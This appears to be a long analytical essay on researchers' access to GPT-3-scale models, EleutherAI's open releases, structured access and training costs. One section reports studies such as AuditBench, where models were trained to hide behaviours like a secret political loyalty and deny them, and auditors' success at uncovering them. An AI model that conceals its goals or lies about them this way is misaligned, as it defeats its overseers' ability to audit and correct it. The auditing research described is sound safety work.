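| Ada | 51.6% | 43.4% | 350 million parameters | 54.3% | 43.6% |
| Babbage | 62.4% | 54.5% | 1.3 billion | 63.6% | 54.7% |
| Curie | 68.5% | 68.5% | 6.7 billion | 70.3% | 67.4% |
| Davinci | 74.8% | 78.1% | 175 billion | 76.2% | 78.9% |

EleutherAI called its evidence about Ada's size suggestive rather than ironclad. Its tests may have differed slightly from OpenAI's, and it suspected that OpenAI kept fine-tuning the models. Still, Ada's scores are far from those of the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which got 67.1% on LAMBADA and 62.8% on HellaSwag. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had listed Ada at about 2.7 billion parameters in their paper on mathematics. If EleutherAI was right, that figure was nearly eight times too high, and a graph of performance against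 size that used it would have misplaced Ada.

Researchers also could not be sure that the API would keep giving them the same model. OpenAI said at the launch that it was constantly upgrading its technology to keep users up to date. A researcher who repeated an experiment months later and got a different result could not tell whether the model had changed, but anyone who had downloaded GPT-2 could keep using the same file indefinitely.

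### Did interpretability researchers need GPT-3 itself?

Robin thought that these limits mattered less in practice than in theory, because low-level interpretability did not yet need the largest models and other researchers could do a lot through the API. Shevlane's GovAI post *Sharing Powerful AI Models* likewise cites tests of GPT-3's truthfulness and bias as valuable work that relied on the API alone.

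The logit lens and Leahy's classifiers support Robin's view, since both came from models that outsiders already had. Most interpretability researchers in 2021 probably had enough to study. But Robin's view does not help someone who wants to explain an ability that only the largest models have. It also applies only to interpretability. For training from human feedback, Cotra wanted models that knew more than the people supervising them.

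### What later studies say about access to internals

Researchers now usually use "black-box" for access through prompts and replies and "white-box" for full access to a model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access in between, including token probabilities and fine-tuning on one's own data. By that definition, the GPT-3 API was slightly more than a black box in 2021. Most outside evaluators still have only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

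Whether API access is enough depends on the research question. *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) drew on interviews with AI researchers and a review of the kinds of access used in earlier studies. It found that lack of access often held research back, but that the access people needed varied greatly between fields.

Goyal and colleagues' other two experiments show how large the differences can be. In one, they estimated how differently a small classifier treats two groups of people. Seeing inside the classifier reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, whereas asking it more questions reduced the error by up to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap between the groups is a property of the classifier's outputs. In the other, they tried to detect a dishonest developer who passes off the classifier's answer to one question as its answer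 to another. With only the final yes-or-no answers, the detectors did no better than chance, however much data they had. Access to the classifier's raw score, last hidden layer and first hidden layer each improved detection.

The most relevant case for safety researchers is a model that hides something. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams looked for an objective that the organisers had secretly trained into a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team with only API access did not. Because the successful team also had the data, the result does not show that access to the weights made the difference. In a clearer case, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained a model to use what it knew about a user's gender but refuse to state it. The model's activations strongly indicated the gender even while it was refusing.

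The best evidence on the other side comes from Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The three best tools, all black-box methods in which a second model wrote many varied prompts, raised the figure to between 51.6% and 58.0%. The logit lens and another tool for reading activations gave little benefit, and one method of altering activations reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

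These results partly reflect how well the agent used its tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes ignored or misread good evidence from a tool, so a skilled person might get more out of the activations. The best black-box tool also worked mainly on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. It helped much less with models that had learned from examples, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing.

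From its first day, the GPT-3 API offered text completion, in which the model continues a piece of raw text. But researchers in 2020 had no model good enough to write the prompts for them, except perhaps GPT-3 itself.

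## When could researchers download comparable models, and was releasing them wise?

Until 2022, researchers could not download a model comparable to the largest GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Until December 2021, the largest English GPT-style model that worked well and that anyone could download had 6 billion parameters. At the end of that month, the largest had 13 billion, about a thirteenth of GPT-3's size. The table lists the main releases and counts the months from May 2020, when OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper.

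| Weights released | Model and developer | Parameters | Type | Time from the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | T5-11B, Google | 11 billion | Encoder-decoder | 7 months before |
| November 2019 | GPT-2 (full version), OpenAI | 1.5 billion | GPT-style | 6 months before |
| March 2021 | GPT-Neo, EleutherAI | 1.3 and 2.7 billion | GPT-style | 10 months after |
| June 2021 | GPT-J, EleutherAI | 6 billion | GPT-style | 13 months after |
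| December 2021 | FairSeq dense models, Meta | Up to 13 billion | GPT-style | 19 months after |
| February 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI | 20 billion | GPT-style | 21 months after |
| May 2022 | OPT, Meta | Up to 66 billion, and 175 billion on request | GPT-style | 24 months after |
| July 2022 | BLOOM, BigScience | 176 billion | GPT-style | 26 months after |

The Decoder dates GPT-J to July 2021 rather than June.

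The table leaves out some large models that were of little use to most outside researchers. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) report in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that they could not get the public code for Megatron-11B to run, and had heard that the model did worse than GPT-J. PanGu-α, with 13 billion parameters, was a Chinese-language model. Meta also released a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, but it was a mixture of experts, which uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. Black and colleagues judged that no public mixture-of-experts model performed as well as an ordinary model with 10 billion parameters.

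According to The Decoder, GPT-J matched Curie, the second-largest model on OpenAI's API. GPT-NeoX-20B beat Curie by a few percentage points in EleutherAI's own tests. So from mid-2021, researchers could download a model about as good as OpenAI's second best, but they still had to use the API for anything as good as Davinci.

Meta built OPT-175B to match Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on 16 standard tasks. OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten of them when the prompt contained no solved examples. With examples, it did somewhat worse than GPT-3. Meta gave this largest version of OPT only to researchers who asked for it, so BLOOM was the first model of GPT-3's size that anyone could download.

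### Why T5 did not fill the gap

T5-11B was available before GPT-3 existed, and it was larger than any model EleutherAI released in 2021. Google released a multilingual version with 13 billion parameters in October 2020. But outside researchers lacked a large GPT-type model in 2020.

T5 has an encoder, which reads the whole input at once, and a decoder, which writes the output. Google trained it to fill in short stretches cut out of passages. GPT-3 has only a decoder and learned to continue text from left to right. A user can therefore give GPT-3 a few solved problems followed by an unsolved one, and it will often solve the last one without further training. Researchers usually had to fine-tune T5 on a task first. Black and colleagues left T5 out of their comparisons because their tests were designed for models that predict text from left to right.

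How much this mattered depended on the project. Cotra's projects started with fine-tuning, so T5 was an option for them. But a researcher studying how GPT-3 picks up a task from its prompt, or whether it gives wrong answers because it is imitating someone who would, needed a model that behaved the same way. For that work, the best public model when the API opened was GPT-2, which was more than 100 times smaller than GPT-3.

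### Copying GPT-2

OpenAI took nine months to release all of GPT-2, and outsiders copied the model before the release was complete. The best-known attempt was by Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate in Germany. As Shevlane recounts, Leahy announced in June 2019 that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on the project and had never worked with this kind of network before. Google gave him the computing power for free, and he estimated it was worth $43,000. His copy later turned out to be much worse than the original.

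Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, called Leahy and described how propagandists might use such a model. Leahy learned from the call but still leaned towards publishing. He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who did not think the model itself would do much harm but worried about the habits AI researchers were forming. Shlegeris argued that if a laboratory could delay a release without being mocked, it would be more likely to take its time with a later system that really was dangerous. This persuaded Leahy at once. He did not want to become famous as the first person to break the norm, so he kept his model private.

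In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, published a model roughly as good as the largest GPT-2. They had used $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, although Gokaslan said they wasted most of it and that a patient person could have managed with less than $10,000. Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, and Cameron, Shevlane's interviewee at OpenAI, admitted that the copies had contributed to the decision.

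According to Gokaslan, Google was generous with its TPUs, chips designed for machine learning, because it wanted researchers to publish work that showed them off. Gokaslan also said that TPUs were at first much easier to use than NVIDIA's graphics processors for training models like GPT-2. The head of the programme asked the Brown students to release their model quietly because he did not want news stories about Google handing out dangerous computing power.

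Most companies cooperated with OpenAI. Hugging Face, NVIDIA and the Israeli company AI21 Labs all trained models of this kind and held back the large ones, although AI21 thought people were exaggerating the danger. Shevlane calls staged release a partial success. He estimates that it took about four to seven months before someone with bad intentions could download a model similar to the largest GPT-2.

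### How EleutherAI tried to copy GPT-3

A year after deciding not to publish his copy of GPT-2, Leahy helped start a project to copy GPT-3. It began as "something of a joke", he told VentureBeat. He suggested on a machine learning chat server that someone should do it. In July 2020, he, Leo Gao and Sid Black set up their own server, which became EleutherAI. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Anyone could join, and nobody was paid.

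OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, so EleutherAI had to assemble its own. At the end of 2020 it published the Pile, 825 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, including scientific papers, patents, court opinions, computer code, YouTube subtitles and emails from the energy company Enron. Ten people assembled it and left out some sources they considered too biased. Because the Pile was public, researchers could search it to see what EleutherAI's models had been trained on.

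Computing power was harder to find. EleutherAI first used TPUs from the same Google programme that had supplied Leahy in 2019. The team calculated that, even with this generous allowance, training a model of GPT-3's size would take at least two years. CoreWeave, an American cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computers, then offered free use of its machines in exchange for an open model that its customers could use.

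In early 2021, EleutherAI still intended to match the full 175 billion parameters. According to The Batch's *Language Models Want to Be Free*, it had by then finished a model with 1 billion, and Leahy thought the full-size one could be ready as early as August. In the meantime, EleutherAI released GPT-Neo and GPT-J, both trained on Google's TPUs. GPT-NeoX-20B, the first model it trained on CoreWeave's machines, came out on 9 February 2022, half a year later than Leahy had hoped and at about a ninth of the planned size. EleutherAI (2022) blamed the delay on technical problems and a chip shortage that had held up deliveries for months.

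### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters

The most likely reason is that EleutherAI did not have enough hardware for a larger model. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX-20B for 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, which makes about 470 billion tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion. A copy of GPT-3 would therefore have needed about

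(175 × 300) / (20 × 470) ≈ 5.6

times as much computation. EleutherAI's run took 1,830 hours, or 76 days, on 96 of NVIDIA's A100 graphics processors. On the same machines, the larger model would have taken about 14 months.

That estimate assumes nothing goes wrong. Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 A100s, each with twice the memory of EleutherAI's. Over two months, hardware failures led its engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 machines. Volunteers would have struggled to keep such a run going for more than a year.

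CoreWeave also had less reason to want a larger model once it had GPT-NeoX-20B. CoreWeave (2022) announced the release alongside GooseAI, a paid service that let businesses use the model. By July 2022, OPT and BLOOM existed, the latter with contributions from some of EleutherAI's members.

Still, the volunteers got further than American universities did. Biderman later told a US Senate forum, as EleutherAI's executive director, that no American academic institution had ever trained a language model with 20 billion parameters or more, though five institutions in France, China and the United Arab Emirates had (*EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*).

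EleutherAI's supporters were mostly companies with a commercial interest in its work. In 2022, Phang and colleagues thanked CoreWeave, Google's TPU programme, Stability AI, Lambda Labs, the online archive The Eye and the technology executive Nat Friedman, but no foundation that funded AI safety.

### EleutherAI's case for release

EleutherAI gave its reasons in a blog post, arguing that some important safety research requires the weights of a large model and that researchers should do this work before models become dangerous. It also argued that because GPT-3 already existed and had not caused a catastrophe, another model of that size would not cause one either. It said it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters.

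The post also claimed that OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage when it published the GPT-3 paper. The paper showed that scaling up a simple design makes it work much better, and after that any organisation with enough money could build its own model. EleutherAI thought that a few powerful actors would be responsible for nearly all the harm from the technology, and that withholding a model would not stop them. Leahy told VentureBeat that an extremist would find it cheaper and easier to hire people to write disinformation than to use a model.

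EleutherAI's other main argument was that its models trailed those of the leading companies. Black and colleagues said the organisations working hardest on more capable AI already had better models, so they would gain little from GPT-NeoX-20B. They said people with less money and hardware, including many researchers in ethics and alignment, would gain most.

These claims are in some tension, because a model too weak to help people build more capable AI might also be too weak to teach safety researchers much. EleutherAI could answer that the benefit to safety came from giving outsiders the weights and training data, which the companies already had. This is a good answer for interpretability but a weaker one for Cotra's projects, which depended on how much the model knew.

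Hobbhahn and Räuker, two alignment researchers, discussed the problem in a post on the forum LessWrong. Someone from EleutherAI explained its position in the comments, and the reply was that access that can benefit researchers who care about safety can also benefit those who don't. The post roughly estimates the size of each group from a search for 2021 papers, which found 533 with safety-related keywords and about 35,000 on AI and machine learning in general. If the people who downloaded EleutherAI's models resembled the field as a whole, there were more than 60 others for every safety researcher.

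### Shevlane's case for structured access

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) made the fullest argument for keeping weights private. He proposed that developers let people use a model without giving them enough information to change or rebuild it. Developers can then decide who uses the model and for what. These rules are hard to enforce once the weights are public, because a user can retrain the model to do whatever its developer had tried to prevent. Like OpenAI, he pointed out that nobody can recall published weights.

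Shevlane doubted that developers could control how people used a system by releasing only part of it. Microsoft published a chatbot called DialoGPT, which sometimes produced offensive text, without the last piece of code needed to generate replies. Anyone could find a substitute for that code online, so leaving it out only made the chatbot slightly less convenient to use. Shevlane preferred the approach of laboratories that make DNA to order, which can screen each request and don't give customers the machine.

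This approach does not have to exclude safety researchers. Shevlane suggested that companies could let academics run interpretability tests on a private model remotely, which would answer much of EleutherAI's first argument. But OpenAI offered nothing like this in 2021, so EleutherAI's releases were more valuable than they would otherwise have been.

### Did researchers need larger open models?

GPT-2 was already public, so the case for releasing GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B depends on what researchers could learn from larger models. EleutherAI mainly pointed to the ability to learn from solved examples in a prompt, which becomes noticeable only in large models. Black and colleagues found that giving five examples instead of none raised GPT-J's average score by about 5 percentage points and GPT-NeoX-20B's by 6. Meta's models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters gained only 0.5 and 1.8 points. Black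 and colleagues guessed that the difference came from the training data, since both EleutherAI models were trained on the Pile.

The comparison also corrected a claim by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that examples in the prompt did not improve scores on a large test of academic knowledge. They had studied only GPT-3. With examples, EleutherAI's and Meta's models improved substantially. Black and colleagues took this as a warning against drawing conclusions from one model.

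If two models of similar size can respond so differently to examples, a researcher who finds something in an open model such as GPT-J cannot assume it holds for GPT-3.

Besides the finished weights of GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI published a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps of training, about 150 in all. These and the Pile gave outsiders the highest level of access to a fairly large model, though only after 2021.

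### Would others have copied GPT-3 anyway?

EleutherAI was right that other organisations would build models like GPT-3. Black and colleagues ranked GPT-NeoX-20B as the 13th-largest dense language model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) in early 2022. But the developers of the twelve larger models generally kept the weights private, and Black and colleagues reported that GPT-3 was the only one of the twelve that the public could use.

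Keeping weights private was therefore not necessarily futile. A small group of scammers could not download GPT-3, or Google's or Microsoft's models. People waited about half a year for an unrestricted copy of GPT-2 and at least two years for an equivalent of GPT-3. EleutherAI had argued in its post that if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, just about anyone could. Its volunteers did not manage it, even with a good deal of help, which is further evidence that copying GPT-3 was hard.

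EleutherAI believed that governments and other rich organisations, which could build their own models, would do nearly all the harm. The argument for release is stronger if that is right, but it fails if much of the harm comes from people who can afford to fine-tune a free model but not to train one.

### What happened after the releases?

OpenAI reviewed the evidence in November 2019 and found that the widespread machine-written disinformation it had feared from GPT-2 had not appeared. People later misused EleutherAI's models. In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from 4chan's politics board, a forum notorious for racism, and had bots post the model's output there. In 2023, criminals could buy WormGPT, a tool for writing scam emails that was reportedly built on GPT-J.

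Both cases fit Shevlane's warning, since somebody retrained the model for a purpose that the owner of an API could have blocked. But the cases seem minor compared with what OpenAI had feared. This is only weak evidence that release was safe, because nobody can easily tell which model wrote a scam email or a political post. Still, it suggests, as Shlegeris thought in 2019, that models of this size were not very dangerous.

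There is clearer evidence that EleutherAI helped companies build large models. Jurassic-1's developers at AI21 confirmed to Black and colleagues that they had trained it on the Pile, and Meta used part of the Pile for OPT. The Pile probably helped companies more than EleutherAI's weights did, but its effect was limited, because a company that could afford to train a model with over 100 billion parameters could also have paid people to collect text. EleutherAI's training software helped companies less, since it built on code that NVIDIA and Microsoft had already published.

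On this evidence, releasing the models EleutherAI actually built was probably reasonable. The models did little visible harm, and outsiders had no other way to examine a GPT-style model of that size until Meta's releases. This judgement depends heavily on how weak the models were. Black and colleagues likewise wrote that their argument depended on the circumstances of this release, and they urged other developers to think carefully about their own.

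### Did EleutherAI set a bad precedent?

Leahy's later work, which looks like a reversal of his 2019 decision, took place in a different situation. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-2 in stages, and he would have undercut that plan by publishing early. OpenAI had no plan to release GPT-3, so waiting for it would have meant waiting indefinitely. EleutherAI also discussed the risks in public before releasing its larger models, which was closer to what Shlegeris wanted than putting a model online without thinking.

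However, EleutherAI's stated limit was far too high to guide anyone. One quadrillion parameters is more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3, and no developer could have trained a model that large. A useful norm would have specified which abilities make a model too dangerous to release, and how to test for them.

It is hard to tell whether EleutherAI made later developers more willing to publish their models. Zhang and colleagues, who developed OPT at Meta, mention EleutherAI's releases as an exception to the usual secrecy and similarly complain that restricted access had held back research on bias and robustness. But Meta had its own reasons for openness, and its researchers might have released OPT anyway.

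Meta let researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories apply for the weights of OPT-175B, a compromise between open release and an API. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had done something similar in 2019 with Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles. Researchers could email the lead author for the largest version, and he searched for their names on Google before replying.

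This kind of release gives safety researchers everything they need from the weights, but it depends on every recipient keeping them private. In 2023, Meta shared a later model, LLaMA, with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. Researchers approved for OPT-175B also needed several of the largest graphics processors just to load its weights, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

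## What did it cost to run, fine-tune or train a large model in 2020 and 2021?

Anyone who had the weights of a model as large as GPT-3 could have rented the hardware to run it for tens of dollars an hour. Fine-tuning the whole model would have taken about seven times as many graphics processors, and training it from scratch would have cost millions of dollars. The main problem in running or fine-tuning a model this large is fitting it into memory, while the main problem in training it is the amount of arithmetic.

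### Running a model

Graphics processors, or GPUs, work fastest when all of a model's parameters fit in their own memory. At two bytes per parameter, a model of GPT-3's size takes up

175 billion × 2 bytes = 350 GB.

Soon after the GPT-3 paper came out, Li estimated in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, written for the GPU rental company Lambda, that the model's weights needed 700 GB of memory. Li counted four bytes per parameter, but two are normally enough for running a model, which halves the total to 350 GB. The largest card Li mentions had 48 GB of memory, so holding the weights would have taken eight of them. NVIDIA later released a version of the A100 with 80 GB. Five of these hold 400 GB, which leaves 50 GB for the activations.

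Cloud companies often rent out such cards in machines of eight, so a researcher might have had to pay for eight. *MosaicBERT* (2023), a paper on training a small language model cheaply, lists mid-2023 rental prices for an 80 GB A100 of $1.50 an hour from Lambda and $5.00 from Google. At those prices, eight cards cost $12 to $40 an hour, or about $2,000 to $6,700 for a week of continuous use.

Researchers could also rent older cards. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Lambda's *Cutting the cost of deep learning* advertised a machine with eight V100s, NVIDIA's previous model, for $4.40 an hour. Each card had 16 GB of memory, so three machines could have held GPT-3 for $13.20 an hour. The model would probably have run slowly, because the machines would have had to keep sending activations to one another.

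A model performs about two FLOP per parameter for each token it reads or writes, which for GPT-3 is 350 billion. Ten million tokens take 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP, or about 35 V100-hours at the speed Li assumed. At $1.50 an hour, that costs about $52, compared with the $600 OpenAI charged for the same number of tokens. But a researcher would only get near $52 by processing many texts at once, because typing in one prompt at a time would leave the cards idle for most of the hours they were paying for.

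A university could therefore have afforded to run GPT-3 for an experiment if OpenAI had given it the weights. The models that outsiders could download in 2021 cost only a small fraction of that to run. GPT-J, for example, takes up 12 GB and fits on a single GPU.

### Fine-tuning a model

Fine-tuning takes more memory, because the computer has to store several numbers for every parameter. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, list them as the weights, the gradients and the optimiser states. A gradient shows which way to shift a parameter to improve the predictions, and the optimiser is the algorithm that decides how far to shift it. With Adam, the usual optimiser, each parameter typically takes up 16 bytes:

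- 2 bytes for the weight
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight, so that rounding does not wipe out very small changes
- 8 bytes for two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square

GPT-J therefore needs 6 billion × 16 bytes = 96 GB, and a model of GPT-3's size needs 2.8 terabytes. Two 80 GB cards are enough for GPT-J, at $3 to $10 an hour. GPT-3 would need 35 cards, which means five eight-card machines, at $60 to $200 an hour. The memory figures leave out the memory that activations take up during training.

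Researchers with fewer cards could trade time for memory. Khandelwal and colleagues describe three common methods:

- The computer discards most of the activations and calculates them again when it needs them.
- Each card stores only a share of the weights, gradients and optimiser states, and the cards exchange them as required.
- The computer moves some of these numbers to its ordinary memory, which is cheaper but slower.

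Each method slows down a training step. But in experiments by Khandelwal and colleagues, the best combination often sped up training overall, because the freed memory let each card process more text at once. A group with less than 96 GB could probably have fine-tuned GPT-J with these methods if it had someone who knew how to set them up.

Training from human feedback takes even more memory, because it also requires a scoring model and usually an unchanged copy of the original model to measure how far the new version has drifted. If both are the size of GPT-J, they add 24 GB. The researcher also has to pay people to judge the outputs.

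### Training GPT-3 from scratch

The usual estimate for the computation in a training run is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), explains the 6. To predict a token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to change the parameters takes twice as much, another 4. The formula ignores one part of the network, the attention operation, which typically uses less than 10% of the total.

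OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The paper's own figure is 3.14 × 10^23. Li turned this into a price in three steps:

1. Assume that a V100 performs 28 trillion FLOP a second. One card would then need 1.12 × 10^10 seconds.
2. Convert this to about 3.1 million hours, or 355 years.
3. Multiply by $1.50 an hour, the lowest price Li could find for a three-year rental. The result is about $4.7 million.

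Li's post rounds this down to $4.6 million, a figure other writers have often repeated. For example, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) cites it as GPT-3's minimum cloud computing cost.

Li had to guess the speed. A V100 has special circuits for this kind of arithmetic that can in theory reach 125 trillion FLOP a second, but cards in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) later reported measurements supplied by OpenAI. The training run had used 10,000 V100s for 14.8 days, and each had averaged 24.6 trillion FLOP a second, about a fifth of the theoretical maximum. That is 3.55 million card-hours, or $5.3 million at $1.50 an hour, so Li's guess was quite close.

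### Why did estimates reach $12 million?

The rental price affects the cost estimate much more than the error in Li's speed does. *On the workflow, opportunities and challenges of developing foundation model in geophysics* (2025) lists two prices for a V100 in 2020, $0.66 and $2.48 an hour, and puts the cost of GPT-3 at $9 million, which is consistent with the higher price. The table shows what OpenAI's 3.55 million card-hours would cost at different prices.

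| Price of one V100 for an hour | Cost of training GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| $0.55 (Lambda's eight-card machine) | $2.0 million |
| $0.66 | $2.3 million |
| $1.50 (Li) | $5.3 million |
| $2.48 | $8.8 million |
| $3.38 | $12.0 million |

When the API opened in June 2020, VentureBeat reported that GPT-3 had cost more than $12 million to train, but gave no source or method. A price of $3.38 an hour would produce that figure, as would a price of $2.48 with about a third more computation, for instance for failed runs. More likely, the figure came from a high rental price and a cautious guess about speed, since OpenAI had by then published the number of FLOP but not the hours.

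The lowest figures in the table are probably too low. Lambda's $0.55 was the price of a single machine with small cards, and nobody could have rented 10,000 closely connected V100s by ordering 1,250 of those machines. A customer in 2020 would realistically have paid about $5 million to $12 million.

OpenAI may not have paid customer prices to train GPT-3. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* warns that large technology companies' internal costs can differ greatly from what their customers pay for the same computing. OpenAI trained the model in a Microsoft data centre, and part of Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI went towards a supercomputer there. Electricity was a small part of the cost, since the run used 1,287 megawatt-hours, which would cost about $129,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

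### The same run on newer cards

The A100, which EleutherAI and Meta used for their large models, can in theory perform about 312 trillion FLOP a second. The share of this that a training run achieves, called its utilisation, depends on the software and on how fast the cards can exchange data. EleutherAI's run for GPT-NeoX-20B is a realistic example. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on 470 billion tokens takes about 5.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and EleutherAI's 96 cards did this in 1,830 hours. Each card therefore averaged about 89 trillion useful FLOP a second, a utilisation of 29%.

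This table shows what GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP would cost on A100s, again at mid-2023 prices. The lowest price is Lambda's for an 80 GB card, the highest is Amazon's for a 40 GB card, and $2.50 is the intermediate price that *MosaicBERT* uses.

| Utilisation | Card-hours | At $1.50 | At $2.50 | At $4.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.40 million | $2.1 million | $3.5 million | $5.7 million |
| 30% | 0.93 million | $1.4 million | $2.3 million | $3.8 million |
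| 40% | 0.70 million | $1.0 million | $1.7 million | $2.9 million |

At EleutherAI's utilisation and the intermediate price, the run costs about $2.3 million, half of Li's estimate. A buyer in 2021 might well have paid more, because the A100 was newer then and chips were scarce.

Prices fell quickly afterwards. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power one dollar buys from machine-learning GPUs has doubled about every two years. They also cite a claim by Mosaic that in 2022 it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the 2020 price. Cheaper hardware alone can't explain a tenfold drop in two years, so most of the saving must have come from using the hardware more efficiently and improving training methods. Mosaic sold training services, so it had a reason to advertise a low price. Even so, training a copy of GPT-3 would have cost several times as much in 2020 as in 2022.

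### What the price of one run leaves out

All these estimates cover a single successful run. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum pointed out in a 2019 paper on the energy use of language models that developers usually need many attempts before a run succeeds. Patterson and colleagues agree, but add that a run lasting weeks is too expensive to repeat often, so developers probably experiment on a smaller scale first. In the one case they cite, the exploratory work took about as much computation as the final training. If the same was true of GPT-3, Li's estimate of $4.7 million would rise to more than $9 million.

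One case is weak evidence for a general rule, and outsiders' estimates of such costs can be badly wrong. Strubell and her co-authors also estimated the energy Google used in an automated search for a better network design. According to Patterson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, that estimate was 18.7 times too high even for an average organisation. Strubell's team had assumed that Google searched with full-size models, but it used small substitutes. Journalists then confused the energy used in the whole search with the energy needed to train one model.

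Researchers who want to know how a behaviour changes with model size need a series of models. OpenAI trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Going by the figures in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), the seven together took about 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, 14% of the compute used to train the full-size GPT-3. At Li's prices, they would add about $660,000 to the training cost.

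Staff may have been harder to obtain than hardware. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) lists the skills needed, including distributed systems, cluster management and low-level GPU programming. Everyone who wrote it worked at Anthropic, an AI company that was training such models itself. Companies were competing for engineers with these skills, and hiring five at $200,000 a year each would add $1 million to a project's annual cost.

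A developer also has to collect and clean the training text, as EleutherAI did for the Pile, and store the model's checkpoints. Storing 150 checkpoints of GPT-3's weights, the number EleutherAI kept for GPT-NeoX-20B, would take more than 50 terabytes. A checkpoint from which training can resume is several times larger because it also includes the optimiser states.

### Smaller models and BLOOM

Smaller models cost far less to train. The table gives estimates for five models under two sets of assumptions. Li's set uses V100s at 28 trillion FLOP a second and $1.50 an hour, and the other uses A100s at 30% utilisation and $2.50 an hour.

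| Model | Training FLOP | Cost on V100s | Cost on A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion parameters | 2.4 × 10^21 | $35,000 | $18,000 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | $179,000 | $89,000 |
| T5-11B | 4.1 × 10^22 | $603,000 | $300,000 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 5.6 × 10^22 | $840,000 | $420,000 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | $4.7 million | $2.3 million |

GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, so the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 is a fair guide to its training cost. If EleutherAI used a similar amount of text, training GPT-J would have cost roughly $90,000 to $180,000 at these prices, although Google gave EleutherAI the computing for free. The largest GPT-3 took 26 times as much computation to train as the 6.7-billion-parameter version.

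Researchers could not use a cheaper model to study an ability it lacked, such as three-digit addition. Ganguli and colleagues report that versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got these sums right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right and the largest 80%.

BigScience built BLOOM using a grant of computing time on a public supercomputer in France. The title of its planning paper, *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), gives the size of the grant. The GPUs were A100s, so renting the same hours at $1.50 to $5.00 each would have cost a customer between $1.5 million and $5 million. The cost to the French state may have been different.

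A million A100-hours produce about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP at 30% utilisation, barely more than was needed to train GPT-3, and only 2.2 × 10^23 at 20%, which would not have been enough. BigScience therefore had little room for mistakes with the full-size model, and it tested its design choices on 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 112 billion tokens. Each test took about 9 × 10^20 FLOP, which would have cost about $6,500 on A100s at the intermediate price.

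### How much computing did academics have?

The best evidence from the period is a July 2021 survey of natural language processing researchers, reported in *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023). About three-quarters of the 312 respondents were academics or students. Of the 229 who said how many GPUs they could use, 62% had fewer than eight. In the whole sample, 57% had been unable to run an experiment important to one of their projects in the previous year because they lacked computing power, while 36% had had no such problem.

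Suppose a group had eight V100s with 16 GB each, which is more than most respondents had. At the speed Li assumed, and with no interruptions, it could have trained the 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 in four months, the 6.7-billion-parameter version in 20 months and the largest in 44 years. Its 128 GB of GPU memory would have been enough to fine-tune GPT-J, but too little to hold the largest GPT-3, even just to run it.

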